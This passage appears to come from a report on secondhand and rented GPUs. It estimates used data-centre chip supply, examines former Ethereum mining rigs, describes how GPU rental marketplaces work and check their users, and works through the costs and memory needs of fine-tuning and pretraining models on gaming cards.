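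A data centre with a fixed power supply earns more per kilowatt from new chips than from old ones. At some point it becomes profitable to remove a working H100 just to free its power, so used chips can pile up even while computing power in general is scarce.

Kshirsagar's third argument was that rental prices had already collapsed, to about $2.10 an hour for an H100 in December 2025. That argument was out of date within three months. But the argument about volume has become stronger, because Nvidia's data-centre business now brings in nearly as much in a quarter as the yearly figure that worried Kshirsagar. Philpot, who thinks chips stay useful for five to seven years or more, also accepts that saturation is possible, and expects the equipment now being installed to reach the secondhand market in 2028–2030.

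So a glut seems more likely to be delayed than never to come. It would hurt lenders and neoclouds but help small developers. An A100 draws 400 watts, which costs about six cents an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Someone with one card and a spare socket can keep running it long after a data centre has better uses for the power.

### How large is the yearly flow?

No sound figure exists. Two rough methods at least narrow the range.

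The lifespan of a data-centre chip is likely to be three to six years, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. If every first owner sold after exactly four years and nothing was scrapped, the number of chips resold in 2026 would equal the number sold new in 2022. Epoch AI's estimates for that year, excluding versions made for China, come to about 700,000 A100s and 39,000 H100s, or 260,000 H100-equivalents together. A three-year life would raise the total to 950,000 H100-equivalents, because Nvidia sold nearly 900,000 H100s in 2023, but resale on that scale clearly didn't happen, given how many owners were renewing their H100 contracts. Longer lives seem more realistic, since Microsoft rented out V100s until September 2025, about seven and a half years after their launch. Some retired chips are also scrapped or moved to another job inside the same company.

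The other method estimates the number of GPUs from their total value. Standard Mobile Company values the GPUs displaced in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion, or $2.1 billion a year, but doesn't show how it reached that figure. The annual value would equal about 180,000 H100-equivalents if all the GPUs were A100s at the prices the company quotes, or 105,000 if all were H100s at $20,000 each.

A range of 50,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents covers the estimates from both methods and allows for chips that never reach a buyer. The low end is a judgement that assumes about a fifth of the chips in the four-year figure are resold.

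This supply is tiny next to new production. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, chip companies sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and the computing power they sell each quarter is doubling every nine months. But the secondhand supply is still plenty for small developers, since even 50,000 H100-equivalents a year would be about 160,000 A100s, enough to fill 20,000 eight-GPU servers.

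### What Ethereum's miners left behind

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, paid people to run GPUs until 2022. Miners competed to find a number that, combined with a batch of transactions, gave a result below a set target. They could only guess, millions of times a second on each card, and whoever found a valid number first earned new coins. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to proof of stake, which selects participants by the coins they have deposited, so miners could no longer earn anything on it with GPUs.

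Nobody counted the cards, but their number can be estimated from the network's speed. Shortly before the switch, miners were making about 900 trillion guesses a second. An RTX 3070, a common mining card, made about 60 million, so 15 million of them would have been enough. Reaching the same speed would have taken 9 million of the faster RTX 3080 or 30 million of the older Radeon RX 580. The actual fleet was a mixture, and purpose-built mining chips made some of the guesses. The total was probably between 10 and 20 million GPUs.

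Even 15 million RTX 3070s would have matched the 8-bit speed of only about 1.2 million H100s, and many of the actual cards were older and slower. The previous section's estimate of the world's gaming cards includes few of them because it counts only sales since January 2024.

There are no reliable figures for how many of the mining cards went where. Many went to gamers through eBay and its Chinese equivalents, which helped push down the price of used cards that autumn. Some miners switched to smaller coins such as Ethereum Classic, but these didn't earn nearly enough to keep the whole fleet running. Others listed their better cards on rental marketplaces. Nvidia's mining-only CMP cards had no video output, so gamers had no use for them, and many were presumably scrapped.

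A few miners became AI hosting companies. CoreWeave started in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto, and by the end of 2025 it had $66.8 billion of contracted future revenue, according to Barkr. It built that business on new data-centre accelerators rather than its old mining cards. HIVE, a listed Canadian miner, moved part of its Nvidia fleet to AI work.

Bitcoin miners such as IREN have followed, though their mining machines were never GPUs. Bitcoin mining chips can do only one calculation, so they can't be converted to train models. These companies could offer land, buildings and large electricity connections, which are now scarcer than chips in some places. Some also bought GPUs, and Philpot expects a few of those companies to sell theirs.

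### Why a mining rig trains badly

A mining rig is usually an open metal frame with six to twelve gaming cards, a cheap motherboard and one or more large power supplies. It looks like a small AI server, but its builder saved money on everything that mining didn't need.

The worst part of a former mining rig is the links between its cards. In mining, each card works independently and sends only a few bytes when it finds a solution, so miners connected the cards with "riser" cables that use one PCIe lane instead of sixteen. One third-generation PCIe lane carries at best about 1 GB a second in each direction, and many rigs ran slower. If six cards train copies of a model with one billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, each card must send about 3.3 GB per step to combine their corrections by the usual method. That takes more than three seconds through a riser and about a tenth of a second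 through a full fourth-generation slot. The calculation may take less than a second, so cards on risers would spend most of their time waiting.

Former mining cards are also short on memory. To mine Ethereum, a card had to hold a data file that had grown to just over 5 GB by 2022, and money spent on memory beyond that was wasted. Miners therefore bought 6 GB and 8 GB cards, which can't hold even an eight-billion-parameter model at 16 bits.

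A mining rig often has a two-core Celeron and 4 or 8 GB of system memory, because mining gives the processor almost nothing to do. In training, the processor has to read, prepare and deliver the data for every card. It also determines the number of PCIe lanes, and such a Celeron provides only 16 for the whole machine.

A former mining rig's power supply may be too small for training models. Miners slowed the cards' processors to save electricity, since mining depended mainly on memory speed. An RTX 3070 set up for mining drew about 120 watts, but it can draw 220 watts when training a model.

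### Converting one rig

A rig with six RTX 3090s, which have 24 GB each, is a favourable case. The owner can keep the cards, the frame and the existing power supplies, but has to replace nearly everything else.

ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026) values the eBay supercomputer's 4,200 used 64-core server processors, each with 128 PCIe lanes, at about $3 million, or only about $700 each. The other prices below are round planning figures and will vary, especially for memory.

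| Part | Why | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Server motherboard with at least six full slots | The mining board has one-lane slots | $600 |
| Used 64-core processor | Feeds the cards and supplies 96 lanes for them | $700 |
| 128 GB of server memory | Replaces 4–8 GB | $800 |
| 2 TB solid-state drive | Holds models and training data | $300 |
| Six full-width riser cables | Replace the one-lane risers | $300 |
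| Additional 1,600-watt power supply | The cards alone can draw 2,100 watts | $350 |
| Processor cooler and cables | | $150 |
| Total | | $3,200 |

The machine has 144 GB of GPU memory. On paper, it has 86% of an H100's speed in 8-bit operations and 43% in the usual training mode. The cards still exchange data over PCIe, and in the United States the machine needs either a 240-volt circuit or two separate ordinary circuits.

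With six RTX 3070s, the parts cost about the same, but the converted machine has only 48 GB of GPU memory, split into 8 GB per card. The new parts alone cost $67 per gigabyte, compared with about $62 per gigabyte for a new RTX 5090 at its launch price. The owner of an ordinary mining rig would do better to sell the cards and put the money towards one larger card.

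## How do GPU rental marketplaces work, and whom do they let in?

Rental marketplaces let in almost anyone with an email address and a way to pay. Most of those that publish their rules check machine owners more carefully than renters. Together, the marketplaces probably offer the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, though the evidence is weak and anything from 7,500 to 75,000 is possible. Rental prices rose sharply in 2026, and unrented machines became hard to find.

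### One rental, step by step

Vast.ai owns none of the GPUs it rents out. Someone with a suitable machine first opens a host account, completes an identity check and accepts a hosting agreement, according to Vast's page for prospective hosts, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. The host then installs Linux and Vast's software, which detects the GPUs and tests their speed. The host also sets an hourly price, separate charges for storage and internet traffic, and the date the machine will stop being available.

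The renter opens an account, verifies an email address and a payment card, and buys credit in advance. A search page lists machines by GPU, price, location and reliability. The renter can rent a machine "on demand" at the host's price, or bid for "interruptible" use. The highest bidder's job runs while the others wait, and an on-demand rental displaces all of them. Interruptible use suits jobs that save their progress often.

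Accepting an offer fixes its terms. If a host rents out an A100 at $2.00 an hour and later raises the price to $2.50, the existing renter keeps paying $2.00 until the contract ends.

The job runs in a container, a sealed-off package of software that shares the host's operating system but has its own files, processes and network. The renter connects to it directly over the internet. In *Vast.ai*, a review for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel write that when they rented a machine in Czechia, they could access only such a container, not the whole machine. This setup prevents renters from using the usual software for running one job across several servers. Vast arranges clusters on request, but the reviewers consider it mainly a service for individual developers and hobbyists.

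Vast charges for the GPU by the second while the job is active. It also charges for every byte transferred in or out, and for storage even when the job is stopped. When a customer's credit runs out, Vast stops the job and disconnects the GPU, and it eventually deletes the files if nobody pays.

Vast advertises on *For Neoclouds*, its page for companies with spare GPUs, that hosts receive 75% of revenue. At that share, a renter using an RTX 4090 for ten hours at $0.94 an hour would pay $9.40 plus storage and traffic charges, and the host would receive $7.05 of the $9.40.

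### What each party learns about the renter

Vast learns the most about renters. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows it to collect a renter's name, address, email address, telephone number, payment details and IP address, though not every renter has to provide all of this. The policy also lets Vast check whether one person is using several accounts and hand over information in response to a subpoena. Vast also knows from its metering which machine each account used, for how long, and how much data moved.

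The host learns much less about who the renter is. Vast has no established way for hosts to message renters, so a host would normally see little more than an internet address. But the host controls the machine and could in principle read the renter's files and watch the network traffic. The container protects renters from one another far better than it protects them from the host. Vast relies on contracts and hosts' concern for their reputations to discourage snooping, and it advises renters with sensitive data to use certified data centres.

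Card payments go through Stripe, and Vast never sees the card number, according to its *Billing* page. Stripe and the renter's bank therefore know who the cardholder is, but not what the job does. Vast also accepts cryptocurrency through two other processors, whose own rules determine how much they know about the payer.

So the host is best placed to see what a job does but usually can't tell whose it is, and the parties that have a name for the customer can't see the job. An investigator could connect the two through Vast, which has records of both the account and the machine. Nobody does this routinely, and a host who noticed something worrying would have to report it to Vast first.

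### Open marketplaces

Vast is the largest open marketplace, with more than 17,000 GPUs from 350 hosts, according to Sacra's undated company profile *RunPod*. That is an average of about 49 GPUs per host. Some hosts are hobbyists with one machine, but the typical GPU on Vast probably belongs to a small business.

To earn Vast's "verified" label, a machine must run a server operating system, have its own public internet address, and be used only for rentals. A PC that its owner also uses for gaming or mining doesn't qualify.

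*The Supply Side*, a guide to Vast on a personal website, lists Vast's suppliers as hobbyists with one to four GPUs, small operators with 10 to 100, data centres with 100 to more than 1,000, and a few research labs. Many of the small operators are former cryptocurrency miners. The guide argues that neoclouds have little reason to list on Vast, because they can charge more by selling directly. That seems to be changing. Vast now openly courts neoclouds, and its *August 2026 Product Update* (2026) announced hundreds of newly available B200s, which are not hobbyist hardware.

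The typical job, such as running an experiment, fine-tuning a model or using one to answer requests, fits on one machine with one to eight GPUs. An offer of "four H100s" may or may not include NVLink, so two machines with the same GPUs can differ a lot in training speed.

### Mixed services

Runpod rents out two grades of machine through one website. Its Secure Cloud uses professional data centres, while its Community Cloud uses spare machines from hosts that Runpod has vetted. Gaming cards on the Community Cloud rent for less than $0.50 an hour, according to Sacra.

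Runpod had over 400,000 developers by late 2025, four times as many as in May 2024. Vast claims 120,000 users. Runpod doesn't publish its total number of GPUs, and user numbers are a poor guide to how many it has because many accounts are probably inactive. Unlike Vast, Runpod offers ready-made clusters of up to 64 H100s with fast links between the servers, so a small company can use it for training jobs that need several machines.

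### Networks of home gaming PCs

Salad pays PC owners to run its app when they aren't using their graphics cards. Its customers submit containers, and Salad distributes them among the PCs. Any PC can leave the network when its owner wants to play a game, so Salad suits work that divides into many small independent pieces, such as generating images or transcribing recordings, and is a poor choice for training.

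Salad has advertised tens of thousands of GPUs active each day, with the slowest renting from a few cents an hour. Those GPUs are mostly gaming cards, so even a large number of them provides modest computing power. Fifty thousand cards, each with 0.15 times the computing power of an H100 and running for a third of the day, would equal 2,500 H100s running continuously.

### Blockchain-based networks

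On Akash, a renter posts a description of the job, hosts bid for it, and software on a blockchain records the agreement and releases the payment. No company has to approve the transaction. The network is small, with hundreds of GPUs in recent years, ranging from gaming cards to H100s.

io.net also uses a blockchain and pays hosts in its own token, but in other respects it looks like an ordinary cloud company. It takes cards as well as cryptocurrency, and it offers monthly invoices to companies that spend at least $5,000 a month. It has quoted $2.20 an hour for an H100 and $0.18 for an RTX 4090. A regulator looking for someone to hold responsible would find a company behind io.net easily enough. On Akash it would have to look to the individual hosts, or to the firms that run websites through which people use the network.

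### Advertised and verified capacity

io.net is also the best-known case of inflated numbers. It rewarded hosts with tokens for connecting GPUs, which gave people a reason to fake them. In spring 2024 its count of active GPUs fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000, after it introduced stricter checks and a round of rewards ended. Some of the missing GPUs were real machines whose owners had left, so the drop doesn't show how many were fake. But a network that pays for listed hardware, whether or not anyone rents it, will tend to overstate its size.

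Vast's hosts earn money mainly when someone rents their machine, so they have less reason to list GPUs they don't have. A fake GPU would also fail the speed test. Vast's "verified" label is an automated judgement of a machine's reliability and performance. The judgement also depends on supply and demand, so an unverified machine may work perfectly well.

Vast keeps the figures that an outsider would need, but only people with a host account can use the tool that reports them, *show gpu metrics*. For each type of GPU, the tool counts verified and unverified machines separately, and separates rented machines from available ones. The public has to rely on round numbers in marketing or on third parties that collect listings.

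Those third-party records also have gaps. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (Wong, 2026) tested how missing data affects price estimates, using a daily record of Vast offers since 2022. Removing about a fifth of the quotes, mainly from the cheaper groups of machines, changed the estimated price by about 8% on average. The record contains asking prices, and its GPU count is only a rough measure of supply.

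### What they ask of hosts and renters

Vast reserves its most thorough checks for data centres that want its "secure cloud" label. According to *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, they need a recognised security certificate, ISO 27001, and must give Vast documents on their identity, ownership and source of funds, much as a new business customer would give a bank. Fewer than 10% of Vast's hosts have the label. The others go through the identity check at sign-up and any tests their machines need to pass.

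Vast's billing instructions for renters mention a verified email address and payment in advance, but no identity document. Vast may ask some customers for more, for instance when it suspects fraud.

Runpod has also checked hosts more closely than renters. An earlier version of its documentation required every host to complete KYC verification and larger hosts to sign a provider agreement as well. Runpod has since removed that text, so the current rule may differ. Renters must declare when they open an account that they comply with US sanctions and export controls, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms. Renters who declare this falsely can lose the account and face prosecution or fines. But Runpod can't confirm a renter's identity from this declaration, and a dishonest renter can easily make a false one.

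Salad sells credit in advance and has more contact with customers who place larger orders. Customers must contact the company to get a volume discount on $10,000 or more, and Salad directs purchases above $150,000 to its staff. io.net's invoicing has a similar effect, because a company that lets customers pay later needs to know who owes it money. Large customers of both companies therefore end up talking to a person for commercial reasons, but most small developers spend too little for that to happen.

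Akash's software has no step for inspecting documents. Only a host, or a company whose website connects renters to the network, can check renters, and each sees only its own customers.

Other marketplaces have different rules. SF Compute requires compliance with export and sanctions law in its contract and takes payment before delivery. MicroDC's *Terms of Service* (2026) go much further, requiring both hosts and renters to upload a government identity document and pass a "liveness" check, which tests that a real person is in front of the camera. MicroDC's example shows that the procedure is ordinary, but because MicroDC is little known, it doesn't show that a large marketplace could do this without losing customers.

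Hosts face more checks than renters, probably for two reasons. Marketplaces pay hosts, which raises tax and money-laundering concerns, and they need renters to trust a stranger's machine. A renter who pays in advance poses little financial risk. The checks therefore address the marketplace's own commercial problems, which mostly don't include misuse of the computing power.

### Why renting became more expensive in 2026

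The price of one-year H100 contracts rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. By then, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. Half the companies that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none available, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

The rise continued in the autumn. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reported that Nebius, a large neocloud, raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% from 1 October. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the end of November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price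 Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B200 at $9.52 an hour and reported that H100 and H200 prices were still rising. These series measure different things, so the gap between $2.35 and $2.74 isn't a precise growth rate, but they all indicate that prices rose.

Posted prices can hide a shortage. Most companies that rent GPUs on demand set a fixed price and seldom change it, so when demand rises the machines fill up first and the price moves later. On Vast each host sets its own price, and the spread is wide. Basu (2026), in *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, recorded these offers on 31 May 2026:

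| GPU | Lowest price an hour | Median price an hour |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | $0.16 | $0.34 |
| RTX 4090 | $0.40 | $0.94 |
| RTX 5090 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| A100 (SXM) | $0.67 | $1.14 |
| H100 (SXM) | $1.47 | $4.18 |

The H100 figures cover only the ten offers available that day. The cheapest machines tend to be rented first, so the median renter probably paid less than the median asking price. The lowest prices are even less reliable. For example, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* has listed an H100 at 16 cents an hour, a price a developer could hardly count on.

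Small developers competed for cheap cards with cryptocurrency miners as well as AI companies. In May 2026, mining software appeared for Pearl, a cryptocurrency that pays people for multiplying large tables of numbers. Basu found that miners could use random numbers and that the main mining program showed no sign of running AI models, although Pearl's backers promoted the work as useful for AI. Within two weeks of the software's appearance, rental prices for budget cards on Vast rose by 38%, and the share of those cards in use rose from 57% to 94%. The monthly bill for a researcher renting 100 hours would have risen from $15 to $21.

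Data-centre GPUs, which were less attractive to miners, became about 15% more expensive over the same period. Basu subtracts this from the 38% and attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl. That is reasonable if the two groups' prices would have moved together without Pearl. Both had been stable for six months, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

### What the shortage means for a small renter

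Most small jobs remain affordable. Renting eight H100s for one day (192 GPU-hours) would cost $526 at the October transaction price. A year earlier, the same hours would have cost $326 at $1.70 each, a rate available only to customers who signed for a whole year. The extra $200 matters to a student, though much less to a company.

Finding the machines is the bigger problem. SemiAnalysis found that some big neoclouds had stopped renting out single eight-GPU servers. That leaves a developer who wants one server for a weekend with on-demand services and marketplaces, so the shortage may be pushing small customers towards suppliers that know less about them.

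SemiAnalysis also heard of customers who split up their rented clusters and sublet the parts. A neocloud that had carefully checked the original customer might know nothing about the subtenants.

Higher rents make buying more attractive too. At the median price in the table, renting an RTX 5090 continuously for 70 days costs as much as the card did at launch. A buyer also has to pay for a PC and electricity, and in 2026 the card itself probably costs more than it did at launch. Buying is still clearly cheaper for someone who expects to use a card every day for a year.

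### How much capacity is there in total?

Only Vast has a usable GPU count, so any estimate has to start there. The central figure below assumes that Vast has grown to 20,000 GPUs since Sacra's count. It also assumes that the average GPU is 0.4 of an H100, a little faster than an RTX 4090 by the 8-bit measure, because older gaming cards lower the average and H100s and B200s raise it. The last input is a judgement that all marketplaces together, including Runpod's two services, are probably about three times the size of Vast.

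| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs on Vast | 15,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Speed per GPU, in H100s | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All marketplaces, relative to Vast | 2 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 7,500 | 24,000 | 75,000 |

Some hosts list the same machine on two marketplaces, which is one reason to keep the multiplier modest. The central total is less than 1% of the estimated computing power of the world's gaming cards. It is also about a fiftieth of the computing power at one AI site, Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre, where State of AI's *Compute Index* counts 550,000 Blackwell GPUs, or roughly 1.25 million H100-equivalents.

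Marketplaces could grow quickly if hosting paid better. Basu estimates that Pearl's network had the equivalent of 320,000 mostly modest GPUs within weeks of the mining software's release. By Basu's mining speeds, that is equivalent to about 40,000 H100s, more than the central estimate for all the marketplaces. Some of those GPUs were rented, though. Mining also needs little memory and hardly any internet traffic, so many of the others would make poor rental machines.

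Much of the existing capacity is in use at any moment. If 94% of it were in use, as with Vast's budget cards in May, about 1,400 H100-equivalents would be free. That would be enough to give about 180 developers the equivalent of eight H100s each, but much of it would be gaming cards scattered across different hosts.

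## What can one small developer train or fine-tune on this hardware?

One gaming card with 24 GB of memory can fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model in an evening, which costs a few dollars if the developer rents the card. Eight such cards running for a month can pretrain a language model of about three billion parameters, but it would be far weaker than models that are free to download. The hardware is therefore much more useful to a small developer for adapting existing models than for building new ones.

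### Why training needs so much memory

The parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB at 16 bits each, but training them all takes about 128 GB because the usual method stores 16 bytes per parameter. Two bytes hold the parameter, two hold the latest correction to it (the gradient), and four hold a more precise copy of the parameter so that tiny corrections aren't lost to rounding. The other eight hold two running averages of past corrections, which Adam, the standard training algorithm, uses to decide how far to change the parameter.

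Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of each layer, which the computer uses again when it works out the corrections. The memory they take up depends on how much text the computer processes at once. Software can discard most of them and recalculate them later, which saves memory but takes longer.

Under the 16-byte rule, a model with 1.5 billion parameters would fill an RTX 4090's memory before storing any activations. *Quartet II* (2026), a study of training with 4-bit numbers, reports a similar limit on an RTX 5090, where the largest model that fitted in 32 GB had 1.1 billion parameters.

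Offloading lets developers train models beyond this limit by keeping part of the data in the PC's ordinary memory and copying it to the card when needed. *LLMQ* (2025), which presents training software for gaming cards, tests a 14-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s. The cards have 96 GB in total, but the model would need 224 GB under the rule. They processed 2,900 to 7,800 tokens a second, depending on settings that included how the software moved data between the cards. (A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word.) Four L40S cards, a professional model from the same chip generation, processed 6,800 to 10,000 tokens a second.

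### LoRA and QLoRA

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a developer can avoid most of this bookkeeping. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A layer of a neural network is largely a table of numbers, W₀, that turns an input x into an output W₀x. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026), which applies the technique to predicting what a protein does, gives the formula for the adapted layer:

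output = W₀x + (α/r) × BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16, and α scales the adapter's effect. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, W₀ contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Only A and B need gradients, precise copies and running averages.

*FinLoRA* (2024), a study of adapting models to financial tasks, measured the memory needed to fine-tune Llama 3 8B with an adapter. The adapter had 4.7 million parameters, so the 16 bytes needed per trained parameter came to less than 0.1 GB. But the frozen parameters still took 16 GB, and the whole job used 30.9 GB, which only just fits on an RTX 5090. A more memory-efficient setup could probably fit on a 24 GB card.

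*QLoRA* (Dettmers, 2023) shrinks the frozen part of the model by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so QLoRA spaces them to match the bell-shaped distribution that a model's parameters usually follow. Each small block of parameters has its own scale, which QLoRA also compresses. The card unpacks the parameters when it needs them for a calculation. If the card briefly runs short of memory, the software moves some of the adapter's training state into the PC's memory.

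| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full training, before activations | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA, 16-bit parameters | 30.9 GB | More than 141 GB |
| LoRA, 8-bit parameters | 11.4 GB | More than 71 GB |
| QLoRA, 4-bit parameters | 8.3 GB | 42.8 GB |

The full-training figures come from the 16-byte rule, the two "more than" figures cover only the parameters, and the rest are measurements from *FinLoRA*. Longer texts or larger batches need more memory. The 2025 survey *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* gives about 12 GB for QLoRA on a seven-billion-parameter model.

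At 42.8 GB, the 70-billion-parameter model fits on two 24 GB cards, such as used RTX 3090s, with half the layers on each and about 5 GB to spare. *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090* (Bartlett, 2026) reports a median price of $1,580 in 226 eBay sales from October and November, so the pair would cost about $3,160. One RTX 4090 converted to 48 GB could also hold the model.

On the tasks that Dettmers tested, QLoRA matched 16-bit fine-tuning. But Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that models learned less new programming and mathematics with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, though they also forgot less of what they already knew. A LoRA adapter is therefore better for teaching a model a new task or style than a large body of new knowledge.

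At 16 bits per parameter, the adapter in the *FinLoRA* test would take up less than 10 MB, so one developer could email it to another who already had the public model.

### How long fine-tuning takes

The standard estimate of training compute is:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

Of the six operations per parameter per token, two are the multiplication and addition used to make the prediction, and the other four calculate the corrections afterwards. LoRA skips some of those four because most parameters are frozen, but recalculating activations and unpacking 4-bit numbers take extra time, so six is still a reasonable figure for planning.

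Ten million tokens is about 7.5 million words, or roughly 75 to 100 books. Fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on that much text takes 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP. An RTX 4090 running at 35% of its peak training speed of 165 teraFLOPS would finish in 2.3 hours.

Those 2.3 hours cost $2.17 at the median asking price on Vast at the end of May 2026, which was $0.94 an hour. Rents have probably risen since, but even at double the price the job would cost less than $5. An owner who runs it at home pays about 15 cents for the card's electricity. Few people get the settings right the first time, so a realistic budget covers several attempts.

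A 70-billion-parameter model needs almost nine times as much compute. Two RTX 4090s would take about 10 hours if both ran constantly. In the simplest arrangement, one card sits idle while the other processes its half of the layers, and the job takes about 20 hours. The rent comes to between $19 and $38.

Published timings on gaming cards are scarce. *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs* (2025), which measured fine-tuning on an RTX 4060, found no earlier systematic benchmarks on single gaming cards. In the best-known example, which is older and used a larger card, Dettmers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model in 24 hours on one 48 GB GPU. That is close to the 20 hours estimated here, though the amount of text differed. The resulting chatbot reached 99.3% of the 2023 ChatGPT's score on Vicuna, a short set of chat prompts, so the result reflects conversational style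 more than general ability.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies use it to teach models to reason through mathematics and programming problems. The developer can't prepare all the training text in advance, because the model has to keep generating new attempts as it changes.

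Memory bandwidth limits generation speed because the GPU must read the model's parameters again for each new token. An RTX 4090 reads 1,008 GB a second, so a 16 GB model can generate at most 63 tokens a second when working on one answer at a time. The card can work on many answers at once, since one read of the parameters serves them all, but it must store intermediate results (the key-value cache) for each unfinished answer. For Llama 3 8B, these take about 0.13 MB per token, so up to 30 answers of 2,000 tokens would fit in the remaining 8 GB of memory.

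Suppose a developer has 1,000 problems and wants eight attempts at each, with 2,000 tokens per attempt. Generating those 16 million tokens takes about three hours at best, and training on them takes another 3.7 hours by the formula above, so both steps could finish in about seven hours.

Models that reason at length take longer to generate each attempt. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, asked a new open-weight model from Alibaba to draw a pelican on a bicycle. The model produced 22,276 tokens of reasoning before it drew anything, and took 21 minutes to finish the whole answer on home hardware. If each attempt in the example ran to 20,000 tokens, only three would fit on the card at once, and generating them all would take about 12 days. Storing the parameters in 4 bits could reduce that to three or four days. The attempts are independent,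 so a developer with several cards can also split them between the cards without a fast link.

A small developer can do reinforcement learning on short problems whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic or small pieces of code. Training a model on tasks that take hours is much harder, because each attempt is long and provides little feedback until it ends.

### Pretraining from scratch

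Eight RTX 4090s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation perform about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A common rule from a 2022 DeepMind study is that about 20 tokens of training text per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model trained at that ratio needs 120 × parameters² FLOP. The month's compute is therefore enough for a model of 3.4 billion parameters trained on 68 billion tokens. This is about 1/7,300 of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

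Renting RTX 4090s for those 5,760 GPU-hours would cost about $5,400 at the median asking price. Eight H100s could do the same work in five days at the same utilisation for about $2,600 at October's transaction price, because an H100 is six times as fast in the usual training mode but rents for only about three times as much. This compares an asking price with a transaction price, and at the cheapest RTX 4090 offer the two options cost about the same. Even so, a developer who can find eight H100s has little reason to rent gaming cards for a month.

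Gaming cards make more sense for people who already own them or get them cheaply. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) describes the most ambitious example so far. The group, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used RTX 5090s to pretrain a two-billion-parameter language model on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used 24 cards for ten days and 96 for another seven, for a total of 22,514 GPU-hours. By the formula above, the training took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, twelve times as much as the eight-card month.

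The group put the cost at $6,900, compared with its own estimates of $719,000 for SmolLM3-3B and more than $1.5 million for Llama 3.2 3B, two somewhat larger models. It saved money partly by using cheap cards and partly by using better methods, such as doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which made training 1.36 times as fast with almost no loss of quality.

The $6,900 figure is based on $0.31 an hour per card, which Luo and colleagues calculated by spreading their hardware and electricity costs over five years. That is about the price of the cheapest RTX 5090 offer recorded on Vast in May, but at the median of $1.20 the same hours would cost $27,000. The figure also leaves out data preparation, failed runs, smaller experiments and the researchers' time. An investment firm provided GPUs for the project. Buying 96 new cards at their launch price would cost $192,000, not including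 the servers. Someone with eight RTX 5090s could repeat the final run in about 117 days.

The links between the cards were also slow, because Nvidia's standard software doesn't let gaming cards exchange data directly and everything passes through the PC's memory. The group changed the software and nearly doubled the rate at which eight cards in one server could combine their results, from 14.75 to 27.34 GB a second. The recipe still works with the standard software, but more slowly.

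Smaller projects fit on one card. *Asuka-FM* (2026) describes an image-generating model pretrained on a single RTX 4090 in 149 hours. The stated cost is $49, or $0.33 an hour, but it would be $140 at the median marketplace price. The RTX 4090 did the job almost twice as fast as an Nvidia A40, a data-centre card whose 48 GB of memory didn't help because the job needed only about 15 GB.

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed the hardware academics have and tested how quickly it could pretrain published models. Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. With better software settings, the same training would take four GPUs 18 days, less than half as many GPU-days. The 18-day figure is presumably extrapolated from shorter tests, since a full run would have used 1,728 of the 2,000 GPU-hours spent on all the paper's experiments.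 Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so to finish in 18 days, each of the four GPUs would have to run faster than an RTX 4090's peak speed. Eight RTX 4090s at 40% utilisation would need about 39 days.

| Model | Hardware | GPU-hours | Stated cost | Cost at median rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asuka-FM*, images | 1 RTX 4090 | 149 | $49 | $140 |
| Pythia-1B, 1 billion parameters | 4 data-centre GPUs | 1,728 | Not stated | Not calculated |
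| *Puro-2B*, shorter run | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s | 14,262 | $4,370 | $17,100 |
| *Puro-2B*, best run | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s | 22,514 | $6,890 | $27,000 |

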